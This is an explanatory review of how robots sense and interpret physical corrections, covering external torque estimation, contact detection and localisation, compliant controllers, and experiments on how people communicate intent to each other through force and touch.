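# What force and touch reveal about human intent when people physically correct robots

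## What is a physical correction, and what does a robot feel when it is pushed?

Physical human-robot interaction is the part of robotics that deals with contact between people and robots, either directly or through an object they both hold. Most of the robots are arms made of rigid links with a motor at each joint. A physical correction is a deliberate push, pull, twist or hold by which a person changes what a robot is doing. It is one kind of deliberate contact, which is any contact the person meant to make with the robot, whatever their purpose. *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024) lists handshakes, dancing and rehabilitation exercises among the forms of deliberate contact. Accidental contact is contact the person did not mean to make, such as a bump.

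*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The person wants the mug carried closer to the table, so they reach out and push the arm down.

Suppose the hand presses on the arm with 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a large bottle of water. That force alone doesn't establish whether the person meant to push, what movement they wanted, or what lasting preference, if any, they had. They may have leaned on the arm by accident while reaching for the sugar. If the push was deliberate, they may have wanted the mug ten centimetres lower, or lower and also closer, or they may have wanted the arm to stop. They may want every mug kept near the table because a spill from higher up splashes further, or the arm may have been blocking their view just this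 once. Answering one of these questions does not settle the next.

A robot can't use any of this unless it first registers the push. In *Robot Collisions*, a survey of contact handling, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) have the robot detect a contact, locate it and measure its force before deciding whether it was accidental or intentional. They argue that the earlier steps need only physics and the robot's own sensors, while that decision depends on context.

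### From joint torque to external torque

Few arms have a sense of touch in their surface. What they have is a reading of torque, or turning force, at each joint, either from a dedicated sensor or from the current the motor draws. The raw reading reveals little, because the motors are always working: they hold up the links, speed them up and slow them down, and overcome friction. The robot therefore subtracts the torque that its own movement would need with nothing touching it. *FACTR 2* (2026), which presents a method for cheap arms without force sensors, gives the calculation in this form:

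τ_ext = τ_m − τ_f, where τ_f = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) + τ_other

Here τ_m is the measured motor torque and τ_f is the torque needed for free motion. The terms of τ_f cover the inertia of the links, the forces that arise when several joints turn at once, gravity, and a remainder that includes friction. The joint positions are q, and the dots mark velocity and acceleration. The difference between τ_m and τ_f is τ_ext, the estimate of external torque. If a joint needs 20 newton-metres to hold the arm and mug steady, and a person then presses down with 15 newtons half a metre from the joint's axis, the motor has to supply 27.5 newton-metres, of which 7.5 counter the push.

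In practice the acceleration term causes trouble. Robots usually measure position only, and computing acceleration from it magnifies every bit of noise. Haddadin and colleagues recommend a momentum observer, which avoids accelerations altogether. It compares the arm's momentum with the momentum that its motors and gravity should have produced, and the discrepancy r obeys

ṙ = K(τ_ext − r)

so that r is a smoothed and slightly late copy of the external torque. A larger gain K shortens the delay and lets in more noise. On the lightweight arms they tested, usable gains ran from 25 to 75 per second, which means a lag of about 13 to 40 milliseconds. For a hand on a coffee mug that is quick enough.

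The harder problem is that every error in the free-motion model ends up in the estimate and looks like a touch. *FACTR 2* lists common causes, including friction, play in the gears, and motors whose behaviour changes with temperature. In its experiments, with nothing touching a Franka arm, a common research robot, the arm's built-in external torque signal was off by an average of 0.45 newton-metres per joint, and a conventional disturbance observer was off by 2.4. Half a metre from the joint, those errors would look like pushes of about one and five newtons. A neural network that learned the arm's free motion from ten minutes of recordings did slightly better than the built-in signal, with an error of 0.41.

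An unexpected load has the same effect. When Haddadin and colleagues fixed a 2.4-kilogram mass to the end of an arm without telling the controller, the estimate came out as a steady downward force of about 23.5 newtons, which is the weight of the mass. In the coffee scene, if the mug holds 300 grams more than the model accounts for, the arm registers a downward push of about three newtons, in the same direction the person would push.

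### Why light pushes go unnoticed

Since the estimate is never quite zero, the robot needs a threshold below which it ignores the signal. The standard method in *Robot Collisions* is to record the estimate over a long stretch of contact-free motion, take the largest value at each joint and add a safety margin. This keeps false alarms rare, but Haddadin and colleagues acknowledge that the robot misses light contacts and may detect soft ones late. In one experiment they set each threshold at 5% of the joint's maximum torque and called that "rather sensitive". For two of the middle joints the threshold was 4 newton-metres, so a push half a metre from the axis had to exceed 8 newtons before that joint registered it.

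Model errors tend to change slowly and impacts change fast, so a common remedy is a filter that passes only rapid changes, which allows a tighter threshold. This suits collisions better than corrections, because a person who eases a mug downward applies a slow, steady force, and the filter removes much of that force along with the errors. The survey suggests running a second, slower estimate in parallel to preserve it.

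Fast motion also makes a push harder to distinguish from model error. Quick movements require larger torques, so the same percentage error in the model leaves a larger residue. *Arm stops abruptly at "fast" velocity*, a support thread on the robot maker Hello Robot's forum, describes an arm that kept halting on fast moves but ran normally at the default speed. The company explained that the arm stops when motor torque passes a fixed limit, which fast motion or a heavy payload can cause without any contact. Its remedy was to make the setting less sensitive, which also makes the arm slower to detect a hand.

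*CoPRE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the detection of weak contact on a cheap arm, where weak contact means contact that changes the joint torques by little compared with their ordinary variation. Like the other detectors, it predicts the torques and compares them with the measured ones. However, it withholds the most recent measurements from the predictor, because a push alters those measurements too, and including them would make the prediction partly match the push and shrink the difference. It also gives less weight to joints that are noisy in free motion. The detector reports contact only if its score stays at or above the threshold for three consecutive samples, which takes under a tenth of a second and screens out isolated spikes.

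In the test, two robots pushed stacks of books that took 1.5 to 5.5 newtons to start sliding. Each arm made 45 pushes at two to six centimetres per second. On the ARX L5, a low-cost arm, the method detected 74.1% of contacts, while the two rival methods detected none. On the right arm of the Unitree G1, a humanoid, it detected 82.2%, compared with 42.2% for a physics-based detector and 16.3% for a neural one adapted from *FACTR 2*. The G1 results break down by force as follows.

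| Contacts detected on the G1 | 1.5 N | 2.5 N | 3.5 N | 4.5 N | 5.5 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPRE | 55.6% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 100% |
| Physics-based detector | 22.2% | 22.2% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| Neural detector | 0% | 18.5% | 0% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

The neural detector failed on the ARX arm because of how its threshold was set, not because of its sensing. When the threshold was set only on contact-free runs of the same pushing motion, the detector caught every contact at 5.5 newtons. An arm working in a kitchen makes varied motions all day, but when Zhu and colleagues added such motions, with stops and reversals, to the calibration, the threshold rose about two and a half times and the detector missed every contact.

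CoPRE's own threshold barely changed, but it faces the same tradeoff between catching contacts and avoiding false alarms. Allowing the ARX detector to spend up to 1% of its calibration time in false alarm, instead of none as in the original rule, raised its catch rate to 95.6% but also raised the false-alarm time on new, varied motion from 3.3% to 12.4%. Requiring a fast alarm also lowers the catch rate. The G1 detector caught 20.7% of contacts when it had to raise the alarm within a tenth of a second.

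Two limits matter for physical corrections in particular. All the contacts were through the robot's hand, so pushes on the forearm remain untested. During a long contact, the affected measurements eventually enter the predictor's history, so the difference can gradually fade even while a person is still holding the arm.

### Where the push landed

The location of a touch matters because people choose it. *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) studied touch on a virtual humanoid and found that where people touched it depended on the message they wanted to convey.

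A robot can easily use its joint torques to estimate roughly which link was pushed. A push on one link loads the joints between that link and the base but not the joints further out, so the outermost joint with a signal identifies that link. When a person blocked a moving arm by hand in one of Haddadin and colleagues' experiments, the fourth joint was the outermost to cross its threshold, and the hand was on the fourth link.

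To locate the contact on the link, the method assumes that the person pushes without twisting. The torques then give the force and the line along which it acts, and the contact must lie where that line crosses the link's surface. The line crosses the surface twice, at one point where the person could be pushing and another on the far side where they could be pulling. For example, pressing on the top of the robot's forearm produces the same torques as hooking fingers under it and pulling down. This ambiguity doesn't affect working out which way the person wanted the mug to go. In a test with the arm at rest and a one-kilogram weight in place of the hand, the method located the contact to within about a centimetre.

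Learning can replace the geometry, though it locates touches less precisely. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UniTac*, trained a neural network to map joint positions and torques straight to a point on the robot's body. Its average error was 8.0 centimetres on a Franka arm and 7.2 on Spot, a four-legged robot. An error that size is small enough to tell the forearm from the wrist, but hardly small enough to tell the mug's handle from its rim. The method is convenient, since the Franka data took twelve minutes to collect. But the touches on the arm all fell on ten chosen points, the robots stood still while people touched them, and the method handles only one contact at a time.

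No algorithm can recover everything about a contact from joint torques alone. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) points out that even in two dimensions, a contact has three unknowns, two for the force and one for its position, while an arm with two joints supplies only two readings. A seven-joint arm supplies more, but a touch near the base loads only the first joint or two, so there are again too few useful readings. The direction of a push matters too. If someone pushes along a fully stretched arm towards its shoulder, the structure carries the load and the joint sensors register almost nothing.

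Locating two hands on a robot arm is harder than locating one. Han and Kim (2026), in *Mixture of Flow Matching and Particle Filter for Proprioception-Based Online Contact Estimation*, added a force sensor under the arm's base and tracked several candidate locations for each contact over time. On a real arm, they located a single contact to within 0.36 centimetres and two contacts to within 0.88 centimetres. But two nearby forces in similar directions often look like one force acting between them. About 91% of the method's failures to register a second contact came when the two contacts were on neighbouring links, as they often are when people grip an arm.

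Skin sensors avoid most of this by measuring contact where it happens. *No Need to Look!* (2025) cites a Baxter robot that carried more than 3,000 of them. But according to Fu and colleagues, rigid skins restrict the robot's movement, and soft ones are easily damaged and give false readings where the robot's joints fold.

### Giving way, then going back

How the arm responds to force depends on its controller, and two designs are most common. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) describes impedance control as a virtual spring and damper between the robot's movements and the forces on it. The robot gives way when someone pushes it, then returns to its planned path. Admittance control instead measures the force first and calculates a movement from it, as if the arm had a chosen mass and damping.

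When an arm under impedance control comes to rest against a steady push, its displacement equals the force divided by the stiffness. *Human-Like Robot Impedance Regulation Skill Learning from Human-Human Demonstrations* (2025) used a constant stiffness of 300 newtons per metre as its comparison setting when a robot and a person carried an object together. At that stiffness, the person's 15-newton push lowers the mug by five centimetres. To hold it 20 centimetres lower, they would have to keep pressing with 60 newtons. When they let go, the virtual spring lifts the mug back up. The arm needs no detection threshold to respond this way, and it gives way to an accidental lean as readily as to a correction.

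With an admittance controller that imitates a five-kilogram mass with damping of 100 newton-seconds per metre, the same 15 newtons speeds the arm up to 15 centimetres per second, and a one-second push leaves the mug 15 centimetres lower. The mug stays there when the hand lifts because the controller doesn't imitate a spring. But errors in the force reading also move the arm. The 300 grams of unexpected coffee, read as a three-newton push, would make it sink three centimetres every second.

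Neither controller changes the plan. The force moves the arm, but the planned path, including its height above the table, stays the same, and the arm goes back to following it once the contact ends. Losey and colleagues find the same behaviour across the established methods, including ones that soften the arm as the person pushes harder. In their own work, the robot instead uses the push to revise what it is aiming for. Without that revision, a person who wants the mug low all the way across the table has to keep pressing, or push again each time it rises.

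## What can two people tell each other through force alone?

People often correct each other physically, such as when they carry furniture, dance or steady a relative on the stairs. Researchers call two people doing a task together a dyad, and the exchange of information through force and touch haptic communication. A robot that has to interpret a push faces a problem that people often solve, so it helps to know how well they solve it by touch alone. Several laboratories have tested this by giving one partner information, blocking sight and sound, and measuring what reached the other partner through the hands.

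### Reading an arm that holds still

In *Communication and Inference of Intended Movement Direction during Human–Human Physical Interaction*, Mojtahedi, Whitsell and colleagues (2017) had ten pairs of people grip a shared handle on a robot arm that let the handle slide freely in a horizontal plane. An experimenter showed the leader one of 12 directions, spaced like the hours on a clock. The leader had to intend a movement in that direction without making it, keeping the handle as close as possible to the centre of a circle with a five-centimetre radius. The follower could push and pull the handle anywhere inside the circle. After about half a minute, the follower wrote down the direction they thought the leader had in mind. A screen hid both arms, the partners could not speak, and nobody told them whether the answers were right.

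After 24 practice trials, followers got the direction right in 87% of trials when a dot on the screen showed the handle's position, and in 83% when it did not. Guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. Most wrong answers were only one direction off.

The followers were probing how firmly the leader's arm resisted. To measure this, Mojtahedi and colleagues divided each change in force by the change in position that went with it:

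|k| = |ΔF / ΔU|

Here F is the size of the force on the handle and U is its displacement. A high |k| means the handle barely moves for a given push. In the five pairs who could see the dot, |k| after practice was lowest in the direction the leader had in mind, and significantly higher in every other direction except the two on either side. |k| also predicted correct answers better than force or displacement alone. Both people act on the handle, so |k| reflects both of their arms. The idea that leaders softened their arms in the intended direction is therefore an interpretation, but it fits what the followers managed to do.

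The followers had to push to get this information. If they had simply rested a hand on the handle and waited, there would have been little to feel. They also needed a lot of time, which we can express in bits. A choice among 12 equally likely directions carries log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. With a success rate p, and errors spread evenly over the other 11 directions, the amount that gets through is

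I = log₂ 12 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/11)

For p = 0.87, this comes to about 2.6 bits, as much information as a perfect answer to a question with six options. Communicating it took nearly 30 seconds, which Mojtahedi and colleagues acknowledge is too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

### Small forces between walking partners

Dancers communicate much faster, partly because the leader is allowed to move. *Small forces that differ with prior motor experience can communicate movement goals* (Sawers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2017) studied 22 pairs who stepped forwards and backwards together, joined only by a force-sensing handle in each hand. Six pairs were expert partner dancers, eight had an expert leading a novice, and eight were novices. Everyone wore a blindfold and earphones. The leader heard a beat and knew the sequence of steps, while the follower heard white noise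 and had been told only to keep their position relative to the leader by feel. In the harder version, the sequences mixed steps forward, steps back and pauses in an order that no standard dance uses. The leader stepped about once a second, and a follower who correctly distinguished the three options would receive about 1.6 bits per step.

Every pair could do it, although Sawers and colleagues measured how closely the partners kept together, not how many steps the follower got right. In the harder version, the peak force averaged 15.8 newtons between experts, about the same as the push on the coffee arm, and 6.5 newtons between novices. The direction of the force matched the step, with the handles in compression when the leader stepped forward and in tension when the leader stepped back.

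The experts' larger forces are a reason not to treat force as a measure of how much someone wants something. Experts and novices performed the same steps, but the experts' average force was more than three times the novices' on forward steps and nearly five times on backward steps. Sawers and colleagues suggest that trained dancers hold their arms stiffer, so the same hand movement produces a larger and clearer force.

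Over ten trials, the expert pairs' average error in the distance between partners fell from 57 to 13 millimetres, while the range of their forces stayed at about 31 newtons. The other pairs did not improve significantly. Sawers and colleagues think the experts may have become better at interpreting the forces. But the same two irregular sequences came up in every trial, in a shuffled order, so the followers may instead have started to remember them.

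A more basic objection is that a leader might simply drag the follower along, without the follower needing to interpret anything. Sawers and colleagues reply that the forces were small compared with the 50 to 75 newtons that physical therapists use to move a patient's legs. Wu, Hackney and Ting (2024) examined the question more directly in *Low-force human–human hand interactions induce gait changes through sensorimotor engagement*. One experienced dance teacher walked backwards while holding force-sensing handles with ten novices in turn, who walked forwards, blindfolded and listening to white noise. A metronome in the teacher's earphones ran at 75%, 100% or 125% of the novice's normal step rate. The novices knew only that their partner might suggest a different way of walking and that they should try to cooperate.

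Compared with the trials in which the teacher tried to keep their normal rate, the novices stepped 29% less often when she tried to slow them down and 18% more often when she tried to speed them up. In the eight pairs with force recordings, the force averaged about 3 newtons of compression for slowing and 2.3 newtons of tension for speeding up, and it never went above 20 newtons.

Wu and colleagues then compared the power passing through the hands with an estimate of the power needed to walk at the same step length. The power at the hands was between 3 and 700 times smaller. For most of that range, it is hard to see how the teacher could have been driving the novice's legs. Where the difference was smallest, the hands carried about a third of the power needed, so the push or pull may have helped mechanically in some pairs, although the novices' own legs still had to supply most of the power.

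It's less clear exactly what the teacher was communicating by hand. The novices changed the length of their steps as well as the rate, and their speed fell by 49% or rose by 37%. Wu and colleagues could not determine which of these the novices were controlling. An instruction to take shorter steps would have produced much the same result as one to walk more slowly. The same ambiguity arises when someone pushes against a robot arm's motion, since the person may want it to move more slowly or to stop sooner.

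The timing also didn't show who was trying to change the pace. The novice's body moved about a tenth of a second before the teacher's when the pair slowed down, but the teacher's moved first when they sped up. A robot that assumed the first mover was in charge would have picked the novice in every slowing trial.

The teacher also seems to have adjusted to each partner. In the slowing trials, her arms were stiffer when the novice's arms were stiffer (a correlation of 0.91 across the eight pairs). Wu and colleagues suggest that this matching makes the same force move both partners by a similar amount, which could make the force easier to interpret. They found no match in the other trials. Her arms behaved like springs of 7 to 72 newtons per metre, far softer than the robot setting of 300 newtons per metre described earlier.

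### When the movement carries the message

In the stepping and walking experiments, force and movement reached the follower together. *Force sharing and other collaborative strategies in a dyadic force perception task* (Tatti and Baud-Bovy, 2018) describes a task that separated them by requiring partners to hold a bar still while a force acted on it. Sixteen pairs took part, with the partners holding opposite ends of the bar, which was attached to a small force-producing device. In some trials the device pushed the bar towards one partner with a force that grew over five seconds to at most 1.5 newtons, about the weight of a small apple. In others it produced no force. Each partner pressed a button to report which way they thought the device was pushing. A panel stopped them from seeing each other's hands.

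Each person felt only the force at their own end. If f_R and f_L are the forces felt by the right and left partners, and f_ext is the force from the device, then

f_R + f_L = f_ext

The forces the two partners feel must add up to the device's force, but any split is possible. If the device pushes with 1 newton, each partner may feel half a newton, or one may feel the full newton and the other nothing. One may also feel 1.3 newtons because the other is adding 0.3 in the same direction as the device, and the second person's hand then registers a force opposite to the device's push. Neither partner can tell from their own force alone how much comes from the device and how much from the other person.

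Some pairs shared the force about equally, but in others one partner took nearly all of it. The partners who took nearly all the force did about as well as they had alone. Those who felt almost no net force still did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The bar moved slightly, typically about six millimetres in a trial, and the direction of its movement tended to match that of the device's force, with an average correlation of 0.78. For one participant who felt almost no net force, the forces looked the same whichever answer they gave, but the movements were clearly different. Tatti and Baud-Bovy conclude that the partner who felt the force moved the bar in its direction, and the other partner picked up the movement. They doubt that such a weak force could have shifted the arms by itself. When participants were asked afterwards what strategy they had used, nobody mentioned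 this one.

So two people can communicate through position when they can't through force, apparently without either being aware of it. Tatti and Baud-Bovy compare the two roles to two kinds of robot controller. One partner resists displacement, as in impedance control, and the other gives way to force, as in admittance control. A robot that yields to the lightest touch acts like the second partner. Yielding keeps the force on its arm small, so the robot may learn more from where the person moves it than from how hard they press.

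In another part of the experiment, the partners saw each other's answers and had to agree on one. They became more accurate, although they split the force as before. When they disagreed at first, the person who had felt less of the force usually switched, which suggests that people had some sense of how little information they had.

### Forces that cancel

Two people can also push or pull against each other. If one pulls an object to the left with 8 newtons and the other pulls it to the right with 5, the net force on the object is 3 newtons to the left. The 5 newtons they exert against each other cancel out, but both people feel them.

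Pulling against a partner takes extra effort, but it may help two people coordinate. In an experiment by van der Wel, Knoblich and Sebanz (2011), in *Let the Force Be With Us*, participants swung a pole back and forth between two targets by pulling on cords attached to either side of its base. Either one person pulled both cords, one in each hand, or two people pulled one cord each. The pairs performed as well as the individuals, but their pulls overlapped much more, especially when the task demanded closer coordination. Van der Wel and colleagues interpret this as people amplifying their forces to create a channel of information. This is physically plausible because a cord transmits changes in a partner's pull only when it is taut.

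The overlap could also be a side effect of bad timing, because two people can't time a pull and a release as precisely as one person can with two hands. Bad timing would show up most in the tasks that need the closest coordination. Pairs also don't always pull against each other to communicate. In Tatti and Baud-Bovy's experiment, opposing forces were absent in more than half of the trials and averaged only 0.2 newtons when they occurred. Pairs that produced more of them were no more accurate.

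An observer can easily miss forces that cancel out, whatever the reason for them. In *Recognition of Haptic Interaction Patterns in Dyadic Joint Object Manipulation*, Madan, Kucukyilmaz and colleagues (2015) had 20 pairs of people move a virtual table along a corridor using force-feedback devices, with the partners in separate rooms. Sometimes both partners saw the same target, sometimes they saw different ones, for instance at opposite ends of the corridor, and sometimes one partner saw none. They knew their targets might differ. An annotator watched replays and sorted 1,944 stretches of movement into six patterns, three of which show clearly how cancelling forces can be missed.

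| Pattern | Average force from each partner | Net force | Cancelling force | Speed of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving it together | 8.4 N | 16.3 N | 0.1 N | 7.3 mm/s |
| Persistent conflict | 8.7 N | 3.1 N | 6.9 N | 0.9 mm/s |
| Passive agreement | 3.5 N | 6.3 N | 0.2 N | 2.3 mm/s |

In passive agreement, at least one partner contributed little. In persistent conflict, both partners pushed about as hard as when they were cooperating, and the table hardly moved. These forces acted on the virtual table, and the partners felt weaker ones because the devices could return no more than 4 newtons to the hand.

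Madan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the six patterns from different kinds of measurement. When it had only the table's velocity, it recognised none of the persistent conflicts in the test data and labelled 88% of them as passive agreement. A robot that tracked only the table would therefore usually mistake a person's resistance for passive agreement. With net force, the classifier still mislabelled 72% of the conflicts in this way. When it had the force from each partner separately, it identified 80% of them correctly. The best combination of measurements gave an accuracy of 86% across all six patterns.

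The 86% may be too high for people the classifier was not trained on, because Madan and colleagues divided the stretches at random, so the same pair could appear in both the training and the test data. The labels were also one annotator's judgement of what the partners were doing, although a second annotator largely agreed. *Recognizing Intent in Collaborative Manipulation* (2023) attributes the lack of research on recognising an individual's intent by touch in real time to the difficulty of getting data in which that intent is clear. Researchers can more easily label how two people are getting along.

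Two people can appear to cooperate smoothly even when they have different goals. In some of Madan and colleagues' trials, the partners' targets lay along the same path, one nearer than the other. The partners could push in the same direction until they reached the nearer target, where one of them wanted to stop.

### When one partner gives in

Disagreements also change the people who have them. In many earlier experiments with elastic links between partners, both people tracked the same target. De Vicariis, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Haptic Coupling to Negotiate Motion Plans*, instead started partners with different plans. The 60 participants, in 30 pairs, each used a robotic handle to guide a cursor clockwise through a set of points. They first practised alone, and before each attempt their screen briefly showed a suggested path, which was different for each partner. Then a virtual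 elastic band connected the partners' handles for 120 trials, with no suggestions.

In one group, the two paths took similar effort, and each partner shifted a little towards the other. In the second group, one partner had practised a smooth circle and the other a diamond, which meant stopping and turning at every corner. The circle partners kept their plan almost unchanged, while the diamond partners relaxed theirs. Neither partner led at the start, but by the end the circle partner was usually pulling the diamond partner along. Some of the coordination remained after De Vicariis and colleagues removed the elastic band.

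An observer who saw only the final trials would have learned which plan was easier, but little about what the diamond partner had originally intended to do. A robot could similarly misread the intent of a person who stops pushing because resisting is tiring. However, the experiment doesn't show how readily people give up something they care about, because the paths were only suggestions that participants were free to ignore from the start. Someone worried about hot coffee might resist for longer.

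### Few options, a shared goal and an attentive partner

The tasks made it much easier for the followers who did well by limiting the possible movements. Mojtahedi and colleagues' followers chose from 12 directions shown on a screen, and Tatti and Baud-Bovy's participants chose between two. The dancers moved only forwards and backwards. Wu and colleagues' novices had no list of options, but they had to walk forwards for a fixed number of steps, which left little to vary except the pace and length of the steps. Mojtahedi and colleagues expect that followers would need less time with fewer directions to choose from.

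The partners also knew their shared goal. *Joint Action* (Vesper, Abramova and colleagues, 2017), a review of how people coordinate, describes an experiment in which pairs had to jump forwards and land at the same moment. They could not see or hear each other, but each knew how far the other had to jump, and that was enough for them to adjust their timing without communicating. Knowing the task probably explains some of the success in the force experiments too, since a follower who already knows it needs only a little information from the hand.

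How much two people can communicate through force depends on whether one is trying to be understood and the other is trying to understand. Vesper and colleagues use the term sensorimotor communication for actions that have a practical aim and are also meant to inform a partner, such as an exaggerated movement that makes its target obvious. The leaders in Mojtahedi and colleagues' study knew that someone was trying to read them, and they had 24 trials to learn how to make themselves understood. The teacher in Wu and colleagues' study had more than 20 years of professional experience. In contrast, a person who shoves a robot's arm may be thinking only about the mug and not about informing the robot.

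The followers also did not face two difficulties that a robot does. They never had to work out whether their partner had touched them by accident, because the experimenters had put their hands together on purpose. And in the experiments with an assigned leader, the leader had no lasting preference for the follower to discover. In Mojtahedi and colleagues' experiment, the leader wanted to go towards four o'clock because the experimenter had held up a sheet of paper with that number on it, and the number would be different in the next trial.

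## Do joined partners infer each other's goals, or does the coupling itself help them?

In another group of experiments, neither partner leads. Both people try to keep a cursor on the same moving target, and in some trials a virtual spring joins their hands. People often track the target better with the spring than without it, but researchers disagree about why. Each person may be inferring from the force where the other is aiming, which would mean that touch conveys goals even between people who aren't trying to communicate. Alternatively, the spring may simply steady both people's hands, which would improve tracking without either person inferring the other's goal.

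### Doing better with a worse partner

Ganesh, Takagi and colleagues (2014), in *Two is better than one*, gave each person in ten pairs a handle and a screen. Over 60 one-minute trials, each person saw the target and their own cursor but not their partner's. For 40 of the trials, the experimenters rotated the cursor's movement by 80 degrees, so pushing the hand straight ahead moved the cursor almost directly sideways and everyone had to relearn the task. In half of the trials, a virtual elastic band pulled the partners' hands towards each other. For five pairs, the band had a stiffness of 120 newtons per metre, which pulls with 2.4 newtons when the hands' positions differ by two centimetres.

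The participants knew only that outside forces would sometimes help and sometimes disturb them. In this and three related experiments, 54 people answered questions about the forces, and two of them had realised what the forces were.

People tracked better when the band joined them to a more accurate partner. They also tracked better when it joined them to a less accurate one, although they all believed the forces had made them worse.

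Ganesh and colleagues tested whether any similar force would help by replaying the forces from an earlier pair to new participants, who then tracked worse than they did alone. In a second control, they used the band to connect participants to a recording of someone who had tracked the same target alone. This improved participants' tracking when the recorded person was more accurate than they were and worsened it when the recorded person was less accurate. Ganesh and colleagues concluded that the mutual benefit requires a partner who reacts.

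That conclusion is consistent with both explanations. When a live partner strays from the target, the band pulls their hand back towards the other person's, which reduces the partner's error. A recording's errors stay the same however hard the other person pulls. The benefit may therefore require a partner whose hand yields to the pull, but not one who infers the other person's goal.

In ten people, the band led straight to the target. For the same gap in accuracy, both they and novices joined to an expert improved less than novices joined to each other. If the band helped only by pulling, a pull towards the target itself should have helped most. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that people expect a partner to move roughly as they do, and gain less from one who doesn't.

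### From the force to the partner's target

Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues (2017), in *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements*, turned the idea of inference into a model, which they call interpersonal goal integration. In the model, a person senses the position of their own hand, h, the position of the target, t, and the force from the band, F. That force depends on the position of the partner's hand, h_p:

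F = K(h_p − h) + D(v_p − v)

Here K is the band's stiffness, D is its damping, and v and v_p are the velocities of the two hands. A person who knows how the band behaves can work out where the partner's hand is from the force. If K is 120 newtons per metre and both hands are moving at the same velocity, a pull of 2.4 newtons to the right means the partner's hand is two centimetres to the right of the person's own.

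The partner's hand is still on its way to the target, so its position isn't yet the partner's goal. The model next assumes that the partner pushes harder the further they are from their own estimate of the target, t_p:

u_p = −L(h_p − t_p)

The full version has similar terms for velocity and acceleration. The gain L describes how strongly the partner corrects their errors. To estimate L, the person provisionally assumes that both are chasing the same point and compares the partner's movements with the target on the screen. Once they have L, they drop the assumption and solve for t_p. Suppose the band is pulling the partner's hand left with 2.4 newtons, but the hand is not speeding up or slowing down. The partner must then be pushing right with 2.4 newtons. If L is 80 newtons per metre, the partner is aiming three centimetres beyond their hand, which is five centimetres to the right of the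 person's own hand.

The person now has two noisy estimates of where the target is, one from sight and one from the partner. The best combination gives more weight to the estimate with the smaller variance, or average squared error:

combined estimate = (σ_p² t + σ_v² t_p) / (σ_v² + σ_p²)

combined variance = σ_v² σ_p² / (σ_v² + σ_p²)

where σ_v² is the variance of the person's own estimate and σ_p² that of the partner's. Say the better partner's variance is 4 square centimetres, the worse partner's is 12, and each recovers the other's estimate perfectly through the band. If the better partner sees the target at 10 centimetres and infers that the other sees it at 14, they give their own estimate three quarters of the weight and aim for 11. The combined variance is 4 × 12 / 16, or 3. The worse partner's variance therefore falls from 12 to 3, and the better partner's falls from 4 to 3. A poor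 second opinion still helps, as long as its errors are independent and it gets a suitably small weight.

### What the rival accounts predict

Takagi and colleagues simulated this model and three alternatives, and compared them with data from nine pairs.

| Model | What each partner steers towards | Worse partner when joined | Better partner when joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No computation | The target as they see it, while the band pulls on them | Improves | Does not improve |
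| Follow the better | The partner's hand if it is nearer the target, otherwise the target | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| Multi-sensory integration | A weighted average of the target and the partner's hand | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| Interpersonal goal integration | A weighted average of both partners' estimates of the target | Improves | Improves |

Both partners improved in the real pairs, and only the goal integration model reproduced that. The two middle models probably fail for the same reason. A partner's hand trails behind the moving target it is chasing, so anyone who steers towards that hand adds the partner's lag to their own.

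The first model, in which the band alone produces the benefit, is harder to dismiss. If the link were so rigid that both cursors followed the midpoint of where the two hands would have gone separately, and the partners' errors were independent, the midpoint would have a variance of (σ_v² + σ_p²)/4. If the better partner's variance is 4 and the other's is 8, this comes to 3, so the better partner gains without either one inferring the other's goal. Averaging harms the better partner only when the other's variance is more than three times as large, which means typical errors more than about 73% larger. A real band is not rigid, and errors that both people share, such as lag, don't cancel. But the arithmetic shows that a gain for the better partner is not by itself evidence of inference. The review *Human-machine-human interaction in motor control and rehabilitation* lists the smoothing of erratic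 tracking among the possible explanations, alongside goal estimation and a division of roles.

A related objection, raised by Mojtahedi and colleagues in *Role of Dyadic Interactions on Performance*, is that pairs in these comparisons use two arms while a person alone uses one, so the extra arm may explain part of the advantage. The pole-swinging experiment by van der Wel and colleagues supports this objection, because pairs did no better than individuals who used both hands.

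Takagi and colleagues also built their model into a robot and joined 12 people to it, one at a time. They set the robot's average error two centimetres below the human average, equal to it, or 3.5 centimetres above it. People improved in all three cases, by about as much as they did with human partners. This is good evidence that a robot with this controller can help a person, but weaker evidence about what the person was doing, because the experiment had no comparison robot that tracked the target and ignored the force.

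### Hard, medium and soft links

If partners infer each other's goals through the link, its stiffness should affect how well they do so. In *Haptic communication between humans is tuned by the hard or soft mechanics of interaction*, Takagi, Usai and colleagues (2018) had 14 pairs track a target by bending their wrists. Each person saw the target as a cloud of ten scattered spots, which made its position uncertain. A virtual band connected the partners' wrists with a stiffness of 17.2, 1.7 or 0.3 newton-metres per radian. The experimenters measured effort from the electrical activity of the forearm muscles.

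The worse partner improved more on the hard link than on the medium or soft one. The better partner tracked about equally well on all three, but worked their muscles more on the hard and medium links than they did alone. Takagi and colleagues suggest that the better partner was counteracting the worse partner's mistakes, which a stiff link passes on in full.

A soft link blurs the partner's goal because the model's first step estimates the partner's position from the force, and every later step inherits the uncertainty in that estimate. A person who can judge the force only to within σ_F can judge the partner's position only to within about σ_F/K on a link of stiffness K. When the wrists are five degrees apart, the hard link twists them with 1.5 newton-metres and the soft one with only 0.026. If people could sense torque to within 0.02 newton-metres (a made-up figure), the partner's wrist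 position would be uncertain by less than a tenth of a degree on the hard link and by nearly four degrees on the soft one.

To measure the blur directly, Takagi and colleagues recruited eight more people, hid the target and attached the band to it, so that they could follow the target only by feel. Their errors grew as the band got softer. The experimenters then revised the model by adding the extra variance from softness, σ_s², to the variance of the partner's own view:

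σ_haptic² = σ_partner² + σ_s²

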